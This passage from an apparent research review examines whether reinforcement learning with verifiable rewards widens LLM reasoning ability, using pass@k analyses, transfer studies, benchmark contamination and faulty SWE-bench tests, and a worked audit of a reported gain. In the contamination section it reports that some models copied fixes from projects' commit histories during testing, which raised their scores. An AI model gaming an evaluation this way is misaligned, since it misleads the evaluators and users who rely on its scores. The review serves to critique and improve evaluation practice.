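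### What the new skill extends to

Sun and colleagues tested how far such skills generalise on another family of tasks, in which the model must write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside polygons and gives their exact positions at a certain time. They trained the same 4B model for 300 steps on 6,000 problems of the lowest difficulty, with a separate set for each complication, such as a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. The model needed no warm-up because it could already solve some of them. After about 200 steps, its success rate jumped to around 70%.

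| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Trained difficulty (Basic) | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| New combinations of trained complications | 60–70% |
| Cases that need a new kind of solution | near 0% |

The most striking result is that the model learned to solve problems that combine complications, such as a moving container and gravity. Before training it solved almost none of these, and its training never included the two together. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to combine because each complication can be its own piece of code. By contrast, Ni and colleagues' string models learned two operations separately and couldn't combine them even after GRPO. Those models had no pretraining on anything else, while Qwen was pretrained on a vast amount of code in which people combine separate functions.

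Training made no real difference in the last row, which covers special starting conditions, such as a ball that bounces along a perfectly repeating path. The model had learned a way to write simulators that worked in new settings and new combinations, but not on problems that need a different idea.

### A curriculum with a few teacher solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains at high k, though only on mathematics, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions to such problems, then ran GRPO on a range of problems that included the hard ones.

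Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 were solved after training. The totals imply that only 38 problems the base models had solved were no longer solved, so gains outnumbered losses by about six to one. Wu and colleagues found the reverse for ProRL, with more losses than gains.

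Some of these figures are doubtful. One starting model, an 8B Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, whereas DeepSeek's older 1.5B distilled model scores 28.9%. The evaluation probably cut off the 8B model's long answers or failed to recognise them. If so, part of the improvement is in finishing within the length limit or in the expected format. The counts of unsolved problems also don't always match the scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86.

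The use of a teacher's solutions is a larger problem for the claim in the paper's title. The few dozen solutions are far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, and they could hardly have covered 226 new problems individually. But the paper doesn't test a model fine-tuned on those solutions without reinforcement learning, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Distillation was already known to raise the whole pass@k curve. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, using the same 7B base model and the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or raised pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four.

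### What a large k measures

Pass@k at a large k is effectively a threshold on a problem's success rate, but all these studies treat it as the limit of what a model can do. If the success rate on a problem falls from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts falls from near certainty to 23%. The problem would count as lost in most runs, although another few thousand attempts would probably find a solution. Likewise, a problem that seems newly solvable after training may have been solvable before, at a rate just below the threshold. Yue and colleagues note that with a large enough k, even random tokens would form a correct answer.

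Large k also magnifies the verifier's errors. If one wrong program in a thousand passes the tests, a model that can't solve the problem has a 64% chance of appearing to solve it in 1,024 attempts. Given the test-suite errors described earlier, Yue and colleagues are too optimistic in considering code safe from this because a program can hardly pass every test by guessing. In mathematics, where a wrong argument can end in the right number, they read the reasoning behind rare successes. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution, so lucky guesses don't explain its wide coverage there.

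Few users will pay for a thousand attempts at a problem that a trained model solves in one, even when good tests can identify the correct attempt.

### Short runs and frontier models

The models trained in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the runs were short by the standards of large laboratories. Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run produced about 460,000 rollouts, compared with over five million for R1-Zero. It used only 2,000 problems and went over each about 29 times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues went over each of their problems 20 times. When training repeats a small set of problems this heavily, updates stop adding solutions but continue to remove variety. A laboratory with hundreds of thousands of different tasks may see less of this effect.

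This evidence does not show that longer training or larger models prevent the loss of problems the base model could solve. ProRL trained for longer than most open projects and still lost more problems than it gained. The two 14B models in Wu and colleagues' comparison lost fewer problems than the smaller ones, but their training and starting models also differed, so size may not be the reason.

Most of the evidence also comes from models that answer in a single turn. An agent that runs commands and reads the results can find information it would never have guessed. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@10 for Golubev and colleagues' software agent, but ten attempts are too few to tell whether the model without this training would overtake it given more. Yue and colleagues name this kind of interaction as a way past the limits they found.

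### What each side now concedes

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether larger training runs could outperform the base model. Wu and colleagues first subtitled their paper "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin", then changed "May Not" to "May or May Not". In the revised version, they accept that training can bring very rare solutions within practical reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* applies its claim only to training without outside exploration.

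On the other side, Sun and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning mainly improves existing skills on easier tasks or with weaker set-ups, and that their warm-up doesn't make every hard task solvable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues agree that, under ordinary training, the problems a model becomes unable to solve outnumber those it newly learns to solve. Cai and colleagues added a teacher because a pass/fail reward doesn't show the model how to improve when every attempt fails.

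Researchers still dispute whether the losses are unavoidable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) claims in its subtitle that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. The measurements don't support this as a rule for all training. The method of Chen, Zheng and colleagues raised pass@1 on four benchmarks without lowering pass@256 on any of them, although its pass@1 gains were smaller than those of rival methods on most of the four.

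A team can check its own run by sampling the starting model and several checkpoints on the same held-out problems, with the same number of attempts, and listing which problems each solves. Comparing only the totals can mislead. On one set of 50 language tasks, AceReason-Nemotron 7B and its starting model each solved 12, with only ten in common.

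## Testing whether gains carry over to other tasks and fresh problems

Researchers who say a model "generalises" may mean that it improved on a new subject, in another programming language, on reworded problems, on problems newer than its training data, or with unfamiliar agent tools. Success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others. A test is easiest to interpret when it changes one of them at a time and evaluators also run it on the starting model, so they can compare gains instead of scores.

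### Other subjects

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning against the models they started from. The 16 benchmarks covered maths, code and knowledge-intensive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.08 points in maths and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-intensive tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over only between tasks with similar reasoning patterns.

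The averages over all 18 models are less reliable. Models gained an average of 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 elsewhere, but three models lost 23 to 28 points elsewhere. Without those three, the average gains are 1.2 points in the training domains and 1.3 elsewhere. The medians for all 18 are +1.7 and −2.5, so a typical model did worse outside its training domains, but by an uncertain amount.

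Some scores are also implausibly low. Before its finance training, one model scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about a third, so the grader probably failed to recognise most of the answers.

Hu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They trained R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B with GRPO three times, each time on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Maths training also improved code, while code training helped maths less reliably. Both lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tasks. Training on knowledge questions improved maths but, oddly, made the model worse at knowledge-intensive tasks too, perhaps because law, medicine and finance have little in common. The team then repeated the maths run with another algorithm and another model:

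| Maths training | Change in maths (points) | Change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 |

The Llama model's gain outside maths is statistically significant, although the paper treats all three runs as failures to generalise because the two columns always differ by about five points. The last column also pools code with knowledge-intensive tasks and weights each benchmark by its number of questions, so whether it shows a gain or a loss depends partly on which benchmarks are largest.

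In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition maths, general questions from the web or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a learned model of human preference that had no access to correct answers. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, measures how often a judging model prefers the trained model's answer to another model's in open-ended conversation.

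| Training | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on maths | 65.8 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 5.2 |
| Maths prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Maths prompts, preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

Maths training raised the HumanEval score by 24 points with almost no programming problems in the data, but chat training raised it by just as much, and a run with only 1,000 chat prompts reached 83.5%. The most likely explanation is that the model could already write these short functions and that almost any reinforcement learning made it do so in a usable form. Results for the 8B model from the same series support this. Before training, it scored only 32.9% on HumanEval, far below the smaller model, and maths training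 raised its score to 87.2%. A larger model from the same series is unlikely to be a much worse programmer, so its low starting score probably reflects how it answered. Yin and colleagues checked for format errors and found few, but they did so on MATH-500, where the gain was only eight points.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same maths problems. Both runs started from the pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base, and the supervised run used correct solutions generated by Qwen3-32B.

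| Training | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Planning, ACPBench (%) | Following instructions, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 42.6 | 10.7 | 69.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.9 | 55.9 | 68.6 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 57.7 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

As with SWE-RL, reinforcement learning on one kind of task left other skills intact or improved them, while fine-tuning damaged some. (The paper prints an average of 60.0% for GRPO on its four non-maths reasoning tests, but the four scores average 51%.)

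The raw scores are more useful than the paper's *transferability index*, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in maths. A second fine-tuned model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 741.5 on other reasoning tasks although it lost six points on LiveCodeBench. The index is so high because the model's planning score rose from a very low base and its maths gain, the divisor, was small.

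These studies agree that maths training tends to help with code, but they disagree about its effect on tasks less closely related to maths. Differences in the starting models probably explain much of that disagreement. Nearly all of Hu and colleagues' models could follow instructions before the training under study. Yin's and Huan's models had only been pretrained, so learning to answer questions properly could raise their scores on almost every task.

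### Other languages and rewritten problems

To test transfer to another programming language, an evaluator should keep the problems and change only the language. Publishing the result for every language also helps, because an average can hide where the gains occurred. CodeThinker's average gain over 17 languages came mostly from Ruby and C++, while Python, its training language, hardly improved. For software issues, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages. Its projects differ from those in the Python set, so a lower score there may reflect harder projects. The change in a model's score from before to after training is easier to interpret.

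Rewriting problems tests whether a gain depends on their familiar wording. For example, adding 1 to every number in a list could become raising every temperature in a table by 3 degrees. The evaluator changes the reference solution to match, runs it to get the new expected outputs, and scores the model on both versions before and after training. Suppose training raises the score from 40% to 55% on the original problems and from 38% to 41% on the rewritten ones. The scores before training are close, so the rewriting didn't make the problems much harder, but only 3 of the 15 points carried over.

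Rewritten problems can also change more than names and numbers. In DELTA's bouncing-ball tests, the model mostly solved problems that combined trained complications in new ways, but almost never solved those that needed a new kind of solution. Researchers who claim generalisation should therefore specify how far the test problems were from the training ones.

### Contamination and faulty tests

Contamination inflates scores in general, and it can also exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning, because a model that recalls a solution once in five attempts can learn to recall it every time.

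Faulty tests make this worse. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Over a third of the 138 had tests that required specific implementation details. For example, one test suite for the code checker Pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

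Such a test lowers the score of a model working from the description alone, but one that has memorised the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework, had probably added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorised. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

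The flawed tasks number 82, or 16% of the benchmark. Vals AI, which has since archived the test, gives scores for Claude Opus 5 at four levels of difficulty that work out to about 97% overall. That leaves roughly 16 failures, so the model passed at least about 66 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have guessed some hidden requirements from the project's conventions, and maintainers may have repaired some tests. Even so, a higher score at this level doesn't show whether a model programs better or remembers more.

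When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which raises scores for every model. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable as written.

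Models could also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, and replaced it with DeepSWE. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73, although neither agent had changed.

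### Fresh and private problems

One defence is to test only on problems newer than all the training data, including the reinforcement learning problems and anything a teacher model was trained on before it wrote examples. LiveCodeBench's dated contest problems make this possible. *SWE-rebench* does the same for software issues, with an automated pipeline that keeps collecting new ones. According to Andriushchenko (2026), its leaderboard set had 860 Python tasks by June 2026, sorted by month.

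The other defence is to commission new problems. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve built DeepSWE from 113 tasks that it wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects and never submitted to them. Hand-written checks test the program's behaviour without requiring a particular implementation.

These are leading scores on the main benchmarks for software agents in 2026:

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Solved (%) |
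|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Second half of 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | about 97 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | July | Best model | 80.3 |
| SWE-rebench, January tasks | Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 52.9 |
| SWE-rebench, February update | Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSWE | May | GPT-5.5 | 70 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | 30 July | Claude Opus 5 | 62.1 |

The two SWE-rebench rows show that a score on fresh problems is hard to interpret without its date. AI-Radar reported 51.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 outside Claude Code on the January tasks, and AI Productivity reported 65.3% for the same model on the February update. The tasks were different, and the organisers had also replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on context length and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt. January's set had 48 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of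 about seven points.

A lower score on a new benchmark doesn't prove that the old one was contaminated. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* suggests that easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks had inflated some models' scores, but DeepSWE's longer and harder tasks could also explain the gap. Senior SWE-Bench (Snorkel AI, 2026) also measures quality, but its 62.1% figure covers only whether the code behaves correctly.

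Comparing models with different training cutoff dates can help explain why scores drop on newer problems. If each model's score drops on problems published after its own cutoff, contamination is the likely cause. If all the models' scores drop at the same date, the problems probably became harder.

### Different agent tools

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded the agent software, the environments and the token limits. A team that tested its starting model before such an upgrade and its trained model afterwards would wrongly credit the upgrade's effect to training.

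Both DeepSWE and the default view of SWE-bench Verified run every model in the same simple software harness, mini-SWE-agent. This makes models comparable but doesn't show whether a gain holds with different tools. To test that, an evaluator has to run the starting model and the trained model on the same tasks in a harness that wasn't used in training. Mehta and colleagues did this with two such harnesses. If the gain is smaller there, the model has probably learned details specific to one set of tools, such as its command format, along with any general skill.

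### A fair starting score

A gain can look large because the reported starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most of them gave starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In quite a few of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when it is measured properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared published figures instead of rerunning the models, and some official figures came from prompts with worked examples, so not every comparison is exact. They argue, reasonably, that reinforcement learning should at least improve on putting a few examples in the prompt.

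The starting model therefore needs a good prompt. *Spurious Rewards* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt (*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*). A fair test tries several prompts for both models, chooses the best on separate problems, and then runs the benchmark.

The scoring program should accept answers in any clear format. SWE-RL's gain in maths over its starting model was 10.5 points under strict scoring but 2.8 under lenient scoring. Strict scores measure a different skill, but they are still worth reporting when another program has to use the output.

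Trained models often write longer answers, so allowing both models the same number of attempts can give the trained model more compute. The SWE-rebench team found that GPT-OSS-120B nearly doubled its share of solved tasks when set to reason at length, with no further training. If the trained model uses 12,000 tokens per answer and the starting model uses 3,000, a fairer comparison could let the starting model make four attempts and submit the one that passes the most public tests. The hidden tests must not influence that choice.

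SWE-rebench warns that reporting only an agent's best run overstates its ability. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five is on average 2.3 points above the mean. Running one trained model five times also doesn't measure the variation between training runs, which requires repeating the training itself.

### Random rewards and other model families

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of a gain depends on rewarding the right answers at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones:

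| Rewarded answers | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards set by coin toss, which carried no information about the answer, still gave the model nearly three quarters of the gain it got from correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse when trained with coin-toss rewards.

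Shao and colleagues show that GRPO favours whatever a model already tends to do, even when rewards are random. Such rewards are equally likely to push a token's probability up or down, but GRPO's clipping removes some of these pushes unevenly. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing Python, which it cannot run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

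This habit can explain only part of the gain. Those figures imply a starting score of 49.4%. If every answer used code and such answers remained as accurate as before, the score would rise to 60.9%. That gain of 11.5 points is about half of what the coin tosses produced.

Memorisation may account for some of the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the test with random and inverted rewards, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the evidence for contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to recall of stored answers.

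The review also cites work that disputes these explanations, finding the clipping bias too small to matter and reporting gains from random rewards in other model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipping to reduced entropy and argues that its own training problems are not contaminated. However, a model trained on uncontaminated problems can still recall answers to a contaminated test. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

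The control is useful whichever explanation is right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random-reward training as a measure of how much a model can improve without feedback on correctness. To test a claim about code, a team would repeat its training run with random rewards, keeping the problems and settings the same, then repeat both runs on a model from another family. If Shao and colleagues had tested a new method only on Qwen and MATH-500, without this control, almost any reward would have looked successful.

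### Auditing a ten-point gain

Suppose a team trains a 7B model with GRPO and reports that its score on 400 contest problems rose from 30% to 40%. All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor reruns both models and corrects one thing at a time, keeping each correction for the next step:

| Measurement | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 30.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
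| Clear prompt and lenient parsing for both | 33.5 | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| Same token limit, average of five runs | 34.0 | 38.5 | 4.5 |
| Only problems newer than all training data | 28.0 | 31.0 | 3.0 |

The first correction credits the starting model with 14 more problems. It had solved them, but the team didn't count them because the model put its code outside the part of the response that the grader checked. This formatting error accounts for 3.5 points of the reported gain.

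The second concerns sampling. The team had allowed the trained model 16,000 tokens per answer and the starting model only 4,000, and had published the best of several runs. Using equal limits raises the starting model's score slightly, and averaging the runs lowers the trained model's score. Together, these changes reduce the gain by another 2 points.

For the third, the auditor splits the problems by date. The score rises from 38.0% to 43.5% on the 240 older problems and from 28.0% to 31.0% on the 160 newer ones. Counting only the newer problems lowers the overall gain from 4.5 points to 3.0. Contamination may not explain all of that drop, since the newer problems are also harder. Testing on rewritten versions of the older problems would help separate the two explanations, because rewriting keeps the difficulty and removes the familiar text.

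The remaining 3 points amount to about five problems out of 160. If the change in success rate varies between problems with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 25/√160, or 2.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +6.9 points. The improvement may be real, but the team would need about 545 fresh problems for an 80% chance of confirming a gain of this size.
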